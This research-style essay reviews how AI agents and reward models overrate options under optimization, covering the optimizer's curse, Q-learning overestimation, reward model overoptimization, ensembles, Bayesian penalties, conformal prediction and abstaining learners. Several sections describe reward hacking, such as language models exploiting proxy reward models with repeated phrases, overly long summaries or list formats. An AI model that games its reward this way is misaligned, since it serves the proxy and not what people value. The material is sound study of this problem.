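Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, accepts that searching every possible plan for the highest score would be disastrous, but doubts that a sensible agent would do it. He and Garrett Baker explain why in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) with a story about two children. One child wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, and the other wants to work hard. As the first child gets cleverer, he looks for ways to raise his mother's rating. He might discover that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at the right angle would make her rate him 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second child has no reason to look for such a trick, since it wouldn't involve working hard.

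An agent of the second kind can still overrate a plan by accident, but it can also think about how it looks for plans. If it predicts that an exhaustive search would return a plan that it would overrate, it has a reason to search differently. Turner says that he usually considers at most three plans himself, and that most of the work is thinking of sensible ones. A reader commenting on the essay compared two ways of getting a language model to write 600 tokens in praise of a company. Sampling from the model should give a reasonable essay, but searching for the text with the highest probability under the model might give the word "good" repeated 600 times.

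Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that an agent still picks the plan that looks best among those it considers, so it may still be fooled. Dai's example was that people search the way Turner describes and still join cults and adopt crazy ideologies. Turner answered that other people usually design these ideas to win converts. Dai thought that many come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions, and Turner conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed. Dai also argued that an AI as capable as a human society might need to search as much as a society does, and that a more cautious AI could lose out to competitors that searched harder. Turner thought that exhaustive search would be a handicap, because the agent would have to spend so much effort to avoid fooling itself.

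In the example with 1% of noisy options, considering only three plans makes a noisy winner unlikely, but the winner is worth only about 0.6. To do much better, the agent has to search widely and still avoid the plans it would overrate. Suppose it searches a thousand options and recognises nine of the ten noisy ones in advance. If it leaves those nine out, the remaining noisy option wins about a third of the time, and the average winner is worth 1.6 instead of 0.2. The agent only needs to know which options to avoid, which may be much easier than knowing how large the errors are. But it still has to know something about where its judgement fails, and the noisy options it doesn't recognise are still the most likely to cause trouble.

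An agent of this kind protects its own goals from its own mistakes. If its goal is a formal target that differs from what people value, it will be just as careful not to fool itself about that target, but the difference will remain. Turner himself warns that if someone gave the second child bad values, "he will kill you".

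## How well AI systems know the errors in their value estimates

An AI system needs some idea of where its value estimates go wrong if it is to avoid options it would overrate. A system that learns by trial and error often makes these estimates with a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow each action. Developers of language models use reward models to score outputs. A language model can also report its confidence in an answer, which people or programs may use to choose between answers. Researchers know more about the errors in all these estimates when they can compare the estimates with true values than when they have to infer the errors from the estimates themselves.

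### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning is a method for learning the value of actions. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will get by taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as it can. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is slightly below 1. When an action brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the system moves Q(s, a) toward the target

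r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) point out in *Deep Double Q-learning* that taking the maximum of estimated action values produces the optimizer's curse. If m actions are worth the same and their errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. A charity evaluator makes this mistake once per decision, but Q-learning makes it at every update and passes the inflated value back to earlier situations. In an endless task with ten such actions at every step, a discount factor γ of 0.99 and fresh errors each time, the overestimate would build up to about 81.

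The highest value estimate can be too high even when the errors aren't random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) made the true values of ten actions equal in each situation, then fitted a separate curve for each action to exact true values at a few points. The curves were wrong between those points, in different places for different actions, so the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves passed through all the known points but were further off elsewhere, which made the overestimation worse.

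Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, reduces overestimation by a kind of data splitting. It learns two value functions, Q1 and Q2, from different experiences. When it updates Q1, it uses Q1 to pick the best action in the next state, s′, but takes that action's value from Q2, so luck in Q1 no longer inflates the estimate.

The correction can overshoot. The target should be the value of the best action, but the action with the highest Q1 estimate is sometimes a worse one, so the double estimate is too low by the average difference in value between the two. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options one unit apart, the ordinary maximum overstates the best option's value by 0.22, while a double estimate would understate it by 0.32. But an understated value is less likely to spread to other estimates, because the next maximum tends to select a different action's value.

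In a video game, researchers can check a value estimate by letting the system play on and adding up its rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues did this for DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that plays Atari games. DQN's estimates were consistently too high, in some games by a huge amount. In two of the worst cases, its scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their alternative, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the same network as the second estimator. Its estimates were much closer to the true values, and it learned more steadily.

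An older copy of a network shares many of its errors, so Nagarajan and colleagues trained two value functions on different batches of experience. Their system beat Double DQN in 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated less. But the two functions share most of one network, so their errors are probably not fully independent.

Double estimators don't require a known σ, and they neither shrink estimates toward a prior mean nor subtract a penalty. They work well in games partly because the rewards are real outcomes. If the system overrates an action and tries it, the result corrects the estimate. A reward model gets no such correction unless people keep judging new outputs.

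### Optimizing a reward model too hard

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimize a reward model's scores. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true values. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained and tested smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

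They optimized the proxy scores by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. They measured the strength of the optimization by the KL divergence from the original language model. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a thousand outputs and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the average gold score of the chosen outputs, relative to the original model's, was roughly

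d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n, and
d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

Under both methods, the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n formula implies that the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. Reward models with fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, though this may depend on the training settings.

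Gao and colleagues considered the normal shrinkage formula as an explanation. It accounts for a gold score that rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not for one that falls. They think the decline comes mainly from off-distribution outputs, which are unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may give its highest scores to answers that are far too long.

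They had also rescaled the proxy scores to fit the gold model's confidence on held-out data, but the two scores still diverged under optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes more generally that a reward model's accuracy on the outputs people compared doesn't guarantee good results on the outputs that optimization produces.

Collecting new labels during training can help. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers covered the same total distance d in k rounds, training a new reward model on fresh labels before each round. If a and b stayed the same, the final gold score would be higher by b × d × log k. The new labels would reduce the loss they attribute to off-distribution outputs, but not the part of the gap caused by ordinary noise.

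Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the true values of possible outputs are independent and normal with standard deviation τ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M outputs and reveals nothing about the rest. Even if every output is a possible answer to every prompt, the expected gain is therefore at most

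τ × √(2 log(1 + 2M)),

however hard someone optimizes. The ceiling is 4.2τ for 3,000 comparisons and 5.2τ for 300,000, so a hundred times more data raises it by only about a quarter. A KL divergence of K sets a second ceiling of τ√(2K). Once K exceeds about log(2M), further optimization can't raise the overall limit but may still exploit errors. For best-of-n, this means that ten times as much data justifies searching roughly ten times as many outputs.

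The predicted growth rate explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests that used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. A developer still needs a starting point, because the safe amount of optimization also depends on how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others.

### Ensembles of reward models

When developers have no true values, they can train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The seeds changed the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model supplied the true values. In some runs, they made 25% of the labels wrong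 to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

They compared three ways of combining the five scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty. Only the last rule uses an explicit measure of uncertainty, and none shrinks scores toward a prior mean.

For best-of-n with up to 12,500 outputs, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were correct, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. With wrong labels, the gold score eventually fell when the ensemble's scores were averaged, but not when developers took the lowest score or penalized variance. In reinforcement learning, those last two methods reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times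 as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. At each model size, they trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each, giving 25 reward models for every task. On ordinary test data for summarizing Reddit posts, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. But two reward models built on different language models ranked different outputs first, from the same set of 16, more than half the time. Reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary outputs therefore differed greatly in how they scored the highest-scoring ones.

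Ensembles used some of these differences. Summaries chosen by one of the larger reward models beat those of the original language model 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built on one language model and 90% for an ensemble built on five. These figures come from a judge trained on the same human preferences as the reward models. A separate language model not trained on those preferences found more cases in which reinforcement learning made outputs worse.

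### Why the members agree on wrong scores

Eisenstein and colleagues also found failures that even their most varied ensembles didn't prevent. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Training for good summaries doubled their length, while training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led them to leave out numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave high scores to these changes.

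Ensembles of reward models tend to measure uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse outputs, but underestimate it far from the training data. The members learn from the same examples, so they may all extend the same pattern too far. For example, suppose people prefer longer summaries up to 40 words and shorter ones beyond that, so that every ten extra words adds one point of true value below the limit and removes one point above it. If the training data contain only summaries of 20 to 40 words, a reward model may learn that longer is always better.

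Suppose five reward models learn slopes of 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points per ten words. They predict that an 80-word summary is between 3.6 and 4.4 points better than a 40-word one, when it is really 4 points worse. The average prediction is wrong by 8 points, but the standard deviation of the predictions is only about 0.3. Taking the lowest score would hardly help, and a variance penalty would need a λ of about 80 to remove the error. Disagreement measures only errors that the models don't share, as with the analysts who all relied on the same trial.

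Even the errors the models don't share are hard to measure with only five models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a variance estimated from five scores has a relative error of about 71%. Someone choosing among thousands of outputs may pick a bad one because all five models happened to overrate it by about the same amount.

### Bayesian reward models

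A Bayesian reward model can measure uncertainty with a single network, based on which other settings of its weights would also fit the training data. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called Laplace-LoRA. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. After training, the Laplace approximation puts a normal distribution around the added weights. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change would make the model fit the data much worse, and wide where the data hardly constrain the weights.

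An output's score has a large variance if it depends strongly on poorly constrained weights. Yang and colleagues subtract a multiple of either this variance or its square root from the score. They tested both penalties on 1,000 prompts with up to 12,500 outputs each, using a proxy with 70 million parameters and a gold model with 7 billion. The ordinary reward model's choices eventually got worse as the number of outputs per prompt increased, and the penalties considerably reduced this decline. An ensemble also did much better than a single model, and adding the Bayesian penalty to it improved the results further.

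Yang and colleagues also show how badly an ordinary reward model can fail. After thousands of reinforcement learning steps, a language model answered a question about companies that give back to the community by repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality" over and over. The proxy gave the answer a score of 7.1, while the gold model gave it −0.9.

The variance is large for some unfamiliar outputs, but it reflects only differences among the alternatives that the network and the approximation allow. If every plausible setting of the weights gives higher values to longer summaries, the Bayesian model's estimates can be wrong and have as little variance as the ensemble's in the example above.

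### Penalties and shrinkage

Shrinkage and penalties both reduce high, uncertain scores, but by different amounts. The table compares them for a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and a penalty of σ² (λ = 1).

| Estimate | σ | After shrinkage | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.8 | −1 |
| 20 | 3 | 2.0 | 11 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.1 | −10 |

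For a given σ, shrinkage removes a fixed fraction of an estimate's distance from the prior mean, so an estimate of 20 loses more points than one of 8. The penalty subtracts the same number of points from both. Shrinkage raises uncertain estimates that are below the prior mean, whereas the penalty lowers them further.

For a prior mean of zero, the two methods agree only if

λ = V/(τ² + σ²),

so the right λ depends on the estimate. This matters when someone changes the width of the search. The top estimate among 12,500 similar outputs is on average more than twice as high as among 16, so the λ that gives a correct forecast for the winner of a small search would be less than half of what the larger search requires.

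A penalty also has a different purpose when the score is already a posterior mean, as it is meant to be in Yang and colleagues' Bayesian model. If the posterior were right, the scores would need no further correction, so subtracting a penalty is a way to be cautious or to allow for errors in the model. But the size of the penalty comes from the same model, so it may be smallest where the model is most wrong.

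Hahami and colleagues derive the common penalties from a single formula for caution. An imaginary adversary replaces the believed distribution of an output's reward R with a worse one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The adjusted score is

−β × log E[exp(−R/β)].

When β is very large, the penalty for changing the distribution is too large for the adversary to change it, so the formula gives the average score. When β is close to zero, the formula gives the lowest possible score. If the distribution is normal, the adjusted score is exactly the mean minus λ times the variance, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

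The variance penalty can be badly wrong for other distributions. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an output 1 and the other two score it −1. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. With β = 0.1, the full formula gives −0.84, close to the lower score, but the variance penalty gives −2.6, far below the lowest score from any of the ten models.

Hahami and colleagues stress that the variance is useful only if it is calibrated, that is, if it matches the real uncertainty. They suspect that the λ developers choose by trial and error partly makes up for inaccurate variances. If so, a λ that works for familiar outputs may be wrong for unfamiliar ones.

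Developers have a practical reason to use penalties instead of shrinkage. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to all the scores for a prompt would leave its predictions unchanged, so zero has no special meaning. A developer who wants to shrink the scores must therefore first choose a prior mean, such as the average score of the original language model's answers to that prompt.

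*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a method more like shrinkage, which gives rewards less weight in proportion to their uncertainty. It reduced reward hacking incidents by 93.6% in GridWorld tests, in which an agent moves around a small grid. However, the weight isn't the shrinkage factor α, because it doesn't come from a prior for true values. Uncertainty is also much easier to measure in a small grid than in the space of possible texts.

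*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) is closer to the original correction. Its reward model starts with a prior over an output's reward and updates it using a few examples of what people prefer. This can adapt the model to a new user or task, but it depends on having relevant examples.

### Limiting how far the search can go

Developers can also limit the search. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts with a reward model whose average squared error is ε² on a language model's ordinary outputs. Choosing the best of N outputs multiplies the probability of any output by at most N, so the average squared error on the chosen outputs is at most N × ε², and the average error is at most √N × ε.

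For scores between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.05, the average error is at most 0.2 when N is 16. When N is 400, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the regret actually grows roughly in proportion to √N. A larger N also makes it more likely that the sample contains an excellent output, so the best N depends on how accurate the reward model is and how rare excellent outputs are.

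Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, does not always take the highest score. It chooses each output with a probability proportional to

(the original model's probability) × max(0, score − t)/β,

where β sets the degree of caution and the threshold t makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method doesn't estimate the uncertainty of individual scores or shrink them toward a prior mean. It penalizes the whole selection for moving too far from the original model's outputs, using a stricter measure of distance than the KL divergence.

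Suppose that nearly all outputs have a score of 0.5, but one in a million has a mistaken score of 1. Best-of-N will almost certainly choose a mistaken output if N is ten million. With β = 0.1, t is about 0.4, so inference-time pessimism raises the chance of choosing one only sixfold, to six in a million. This limit stays the same however many outputs the system examines. But if the score of 1 is correct, the method will almost always miss the exceptional output.

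Huang and colleagues had a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answer school mathematics problems, with N = 8,192 sampled answers per problem. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the original model, while pessimism left it about the same. With the largest reward model, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism improved it by 12.4%. Across all the tasks, pessimism tended to do better, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

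These figures use the value of β that worked best. In theory, the ideal β depends on ε and on how well the original model covers the good outputs, and a developer may know neither. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) deals with a similar problem by combining several models and using a small set of outputs with gold scores to choose their weights. Comparing outputs with gold scores is a direct way to learn about errors, but such a small sample would usually miss rare failures.

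### Calibration during training

On tasks with an answer key, researchers can measure a reward model's errors as training changes the language model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose reward for an answer is its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. In each training run, the researchers compared the judge's rewards with the correctness of 25,600 answers by Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

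The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy through all 100 training steps. A simpler judge undervalued correct answers about twice as much. The calibrated judge also ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often, at every level of difficulty. If the language model had learned to produce answers that the judge greatly overrated, the average reward should have risen above the true accuracy. It stayed below, which is good evidence that calibration can survive some change in the outputs.

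This result is weaker evidence about a more capable model, a longer training run or a search for the single highest reward. An average over 25,600 answers can hide a few that the judge badly overrates. Most importantly, the researchers needed the right answers to see that calibration had survived. For an essay or a long-term plan, they would have needed some other source of true values.

### Confidence in answers

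Training can also affect a language model's confidence in its own answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies this effect in models trained to agree with users. It suggests adding a penalty equal to the distance between the model's confidence and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong.

That penalty would encourage overconfidence. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If it reports 70%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but if it reports 100%, its average penalty is only 0.30. With the squared distance, known as the Brier score, the honest report always has the lowest average penalty. In this example, the average is 0.21 for a report of 70% and 0.30 for a report of 100%. Hahami and colleagues recommend the Brier score for training reward models for this reason.

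Both penalties require correct answers, which are usually unavailable in open-ended tasks. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* suggests using agreement between several answers or several models instead. But a model that repeats the same mistake in every answer would then learn to be confident in it.

A model that is well calibrated on questions with known answers may still be overconfident about the options it rates highest. Suppose a model gives 99% of plans an 80% chance of success, and 80% of those plans succeed. It gives the other 1% a 99% chance, but only half of those succeed. The average gap between confidence and success rate is only about half a percentage point, so the model looks almost perfectly calibrated. Yet someone who searches a thousand plans and picks one with the highest confidence will almost certainly get an overrated plan, which has a 50% chance of failing.

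A probability of success also leaves out much of what the shrinkage formula needs. If a model gives a project a 90% chance of making a profit, its forecast of the profit could still be wrong by $1,000 or by $1 million.

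## What can be known about errors far from the training data

People can't directly measure the error in a plan's value estimate unless someone has checked the outcome of that plan or a closely similar one. Without such a check, any figure for σ depends on an assumption about how well errors in the checked cases predict errors in the others. Some statistical methods make this assumption precise, so people can see how much of an error estimate comes from data.

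### Where a distant error bar comes from

A Gaussian process is a model that gives a prediction and an error bar at every point, including points far from any data. Here each point is a possible plan, and its position describes some feature of the plan, such as the dose of a drug. Before any measurements, the model gives the true value at every point a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation τ. It also assumes that nearby points have similar values. In a widely used version, with what statisticians call a squared-exponential kernel, the correlation between the true values at two points a distance d apart is

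exp(−d²/2ℓ²).

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the value can change with distance. Points much closer together than ℓ have almost the same value, and the values at points several length scales apart are practically unrelated.

Suppose m is 0, τ is 1, and someone measures the value at position 0 exactly and gets y. At a distance d from there, the model gives

forecast = y × exp(−d²/2ℓ²),
standard deviation = √(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)).

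| Distance from the observation | Standard deviation if ℓ = 1 | Standard deviation if ℓ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a distance of 3, the error bar is more than three times as wide with a length scale of ℓ = 1 as with ℓ = 10. The forecasts differ even more. If y is 2, the forecast is 0.02 with the short length scale and 1.91 with the long one. We can't tell from the observation which length scale is right, because both versions of the model gave it the same probability beforehand.

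A second observation would help distinguish ℓ = 1 from ℓ = 10. Suppose the value is 1 at position 0 and 0.5 at position 1. With ℓ = 10, the two values should differ by only about 0.1, so these data favour ℓ = 1 over ℓ = 10 by more than 20,000 to one. But they show only how quickly the value changes between 0 and 1. Using the same length scale at a distance of 3 assumes that the value changes equally quickly everywhere, which may be false. For example, a drug whose benefit rises smoothly over the tested doses may become poisonous just above them.

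Very far from the data, the forecast returns to the prior mean and the standard deviation returns to τ. The error bar never gets wider than that. If plans of a new kind vary ten times as much as the familiar ones, the error bar will be a tenth of the right width.

### Guarantees that need overlap

Conformal prediction does not assume smoothness or normal errors. The analyst sets aside some cases with known outcomes and records how far off each estimate was. With 99 such cases, a 90% interval for a new case is its estimate plus or minus the 90th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99.

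The guarantee applies to a typical case, and the option with the highest estimate isn't typical. For titotal's speculative charity programmes, where σ is 200 lives, the 90% interval is about ±329 lives. It contains the true value for 90% of the programmes, but if someone picks the programme with the highest of thirty estimates, it contains that programme's true value only about 40% of the time.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method to new cases with a different mix of features. They weight each recorded error by the likelihood ratio, which is how common that type of case is among the new cases divided by how common it was among the checked ones. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, after making some conditions more common in the test data. Ordinary 90% intervals contained 82.2%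 of the outcomes, and weighted ones contained 90.8%.

This works under three conditions. The relation between features and outcomes has to stay the same, the analyst has to know the likelihood ratio or estimate it well, and every type of new case must have had some chance of appearing among the checked cases. Where this overlap is thin, the intervals become too wide to be useful, because the method also gives the new case a weight and treats its unknown error as infinite. Suppose the 99 checked cases have a weight of 1 each and the new case is of a type that has become 12 times as common. Its share of the total weight is 12/111, or about 11%, which exceeds the 10% miss rate that the guarantee allows, so the interval is infinitely wide.

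Choosing by the highest estimate is itself a shift of this kind, since it changes which estimates turn up but not what an option with a given estimate is worth. In principle, then, weighting can correct for it. However, Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proved a limit on how well any method that sets a cutoff from checked errors can do. If N is the number of checked cases and p is the allowed share of misses, then for some distributions of errors the real share of misses differs from p by at least a constant times

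√(K² × p(1 − p)/N),

where K² is the average squared likelihood ratio among the checked cases. Without a shift, K² is 1. When someone picks the highest of n estimates, it works out at n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. For a search of a thousand options, an analyst would therefore need about 500 times as many checked cases to bring this limit down to where it was without selection.

A guarantee about average coverage can also hold when the intervals fail completely in a small group. In one of Pournaderi's examples, a group makes up 0.05% of the checked cases and 1% of the new ones. K² is then only 1.2, so the shift hardly matters for average coverage. But 95% intervals could miss every case in the group and still cover 95% of cases overall. If the highest estimates all belong to that group, an optimizer will choose from it almost every time.

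A search may break another assumption of the standard method, that the mix of new cases doesn't depend on the particular data the analyst collected (*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, 2024). A system violates this assumption when it chooses what to try next based on what it learned from its checked cases. Researchers have derived a corrected method for one round of such feedback.

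*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) tested predictions where overlap is poor, using the 15% of molecules least like the rest in each of five collections. On random test samples, standard conformal prediction missed its target coverage by at most 3.5 percentage points, averaged over targets from 50% to 90%. On the unusual molecules, it missed by 41 points in a collection about toxicity and by 42 in one about which molecules reach the brain. The best method reduced these gaps to 1.5 and 21 points, but it gave answers for only half of the test molecules. It left out those with the least support in the data, which may be the ones a chemist looking for a new type of drug wants answers about.

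*Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) avoids estimating the likelihood ratio, which is hard when cases have many features. This removes one source of error, but outcomes are still missing for the kinds of cases that nobody has checked.

### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a kind of learning that doesn't need overlap. For each case, the learner either gives an answer or says "I don't know" and is then shown the right answer. With high probability, every answer it gives must be accurate, and it can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. The cases can come in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, so the guarantee also covers cases found by searching for the highest estimate.

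In one example, an agent looks for the cheapest of three routes. The cost of each stretch of road is the sum of unknown prices for up to three features. After taking the middle route, the agent knows that a stretch with all three features costs 3 and one with only the first costs 1. A stretch with only the second and third must therefore cost 2, whatever their separate prices are, so the agent can work out that the bottom route is worse without trying it. But the data don't determine the cost of a stretch with only the third feature, so the agent says "I don't know" and tries the top route, which turns out to be the cheapest. An agent using ordinary regression might settle on a price of 1 per feature, which fits the data, and take the middle route forever.

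With d features, this agent tries at most d routes before it finds the best one. It predicts the cost of stretches it has never seen by assuming that costs add up, a form of realizability. If roads with the second and third features but not the first cost an extra 5, the true cost in the example would be 7, but the agent would still answer 2 without signaling any uncertainty. Li and colleagues listed learning without realizability as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári, in *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, later allowed the learner's hypotheses to be somewhat wrong and found that learning can become much slower even for simple problems.

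Even with realizability, a learner that must never make a mistake may have to say "I don't know" very often. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if it meets certain conditions, and a learner has to find out which of 40 possible conditions count. A learner that is allowed to guess will make at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" roughly a million times. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners that are allowed some mistakes and some "I don't know" answers.

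Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved a limit for an easier setting. Most cases come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary sometimes inserts others. One of the learner's hypotheses is true. A wrong answer counts as an error, and so does declining to answer an ordinary case, but declining to answer an inserted one doesn't count. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary cases, it can keep its errors over T rounds growing only like the logarithm of T. If it doesn't, its errors can grow like √T, even for a very simple set of hypotheses. Ignoring constant factors, over a million rounds that is about 14 errors if the learner knows the distribution and 1,000 if it doesn't.

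In the proof's construction, the learner can't tell ordinary cases from inserted ones. Guessing has roughly a 1/√T chance of being wrong, and declining has about the same chance of rejecting an ordinary case. Errors still become a smaller fraction of all cases as T grows, but the result shows that a learner needs good information about what is normal before it can reliably treat anything else as strange.

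### Unfamiliar plans and large errors

A system can often recognise that a plan is unfamiliar by comparing the plan's features with the training data, without observing any outcomes. Finding out how large the error in the plan's value estimate is requires either outcomes or an assumption. The error may be small even when the plan is unfamiliar.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained six neural networks on 1,200 values of sin(x² + y²), a pattern of waves in rings around a centre, and tested them further out. The waves repeat, so anyone who knows the formula can find the answer in the training data for 56.3% of the distant test points. The networks didn't learn the formula. Their errors were about 4.4 at these points and 4.2 at the others, although the true values stay between −1 and 1, and their disagreement was only about a quarter as large as their errors.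 The points whose answers were in the training data were also further away on average than the rest, and the networks disagreed about them more, so a warning based on distance or disagreement would have been strongest at those points.

A search through simple formulas found the exact one. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine function from the search, it returned a wrong formula, but the poor fit to the training data showed that it was wrong. This test of whether the search includes the right formula worked because the data had no noise. With noisy value estimates, a wrong formula may fit about as well as the right one.

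Recognising unfamiliar plans is useful because it lets shrinkage favour familiar ones. Suppose a search covers 900 familiar plans with σ = 1 and 100 unfamiliar ones with σ = 5, and the true values of both kinds have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages about 4.5 among the familiar plans and 12.8 among the unfamiliar ones, but the true values of these two plans average about 2.3 and 0.5. A system that assumes σ = 1 throughout will nearly always choose the unfamiliar plan. If it assumes σ = 3 for the unfamiliar plans, it will nearly always make the right choice, the familiar plan, even though 3 is well below the true value and the system still forecasts about 1.3 for an unfamiliar plan worth 0.5.

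This system also rejects good new ideas. If the true values of the unfamiliar plans also have a standard deviation of 5, the best-looking one has an average estimate of 17.7 and is worth about 8.9. The system forecasts 1.8 for it and chooses a familiar plan worth 2.3. Knowing that a plan is unfamiliar doesn't help tell these two situations apart. A badly overrated plan can also look familiar if it resembles good plans in every feature the system compares.

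### What to expect from a new kind of plan

The prior mean matters most when estimates are unreliable, as they are likely to be for plans of a new kind. For example, if such a plan has an estimate of 20, with σ = 10 and τ = 1, the forecast is 0.2 if the prior mean is 0 and −4.75 if it is −5.

Using the average value of familiar plans as the prior mean can make a system reckless. Suppose that average is 0 and the best familiar plan available is worth −1. After shrinkage, an unfamiliar plan with an estimate of −20 gets a forecast of −0.2. The system would then choose a plan that looks terrible over a familiar one that is slightly bad, only because the estimate for the unfamiliar plan is so unreliable.

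Roger Dearnaley proposes a lower starting point in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* (2023). A planner with a badly wrong model of the world acts partly at random, so the value of its results should drift toward what random actions tend to produce. On a test with five choices per question, that is a score of about 20%. In most physical surroundings, it is close to a wasteland. Random changes nearly always make a city worse, for example, because a city is a very specific arrangement that took a lot of work to build. A minefield is an exception, since grenades thrown at random would clear some of the mines. Dearnaley therefore expects mistakes to pull results toward this low level, but not toward the worst outcome imaginable.

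This is a sensible prior mean for a plan based on a completely wrong model. Most new plans are partly right, though, and many couldn't do enough damage to ruin a city, so a mixture is a better prior for them. Suppose a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals has a 90% chance of working as modelled, with a gain of 5, and a 10% chance of failing, with a loss of 100. Its expected value is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5. With a 3% chance of failure, it would be about +1.9, so the decision depends on the probability of failure, which nobody has a track record to estimate from.

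### Whether scientific skill carries over to values

Dearnaley argues more broadly that an AI system capable of taking over the world would have to solve these problems anyway, because it would have to be able to do scientific research. Researchers have to compare rival hypotheses and choose experiments that are cheap and safe even if their favourite hypothesis is wrong. They also have to know where each model stops working, so an AI that trusted its models everywhere would be a bad scientist. Nobody predicts the behaviour of animals from particle physics, and good models usually come with some guidance about where they apply.

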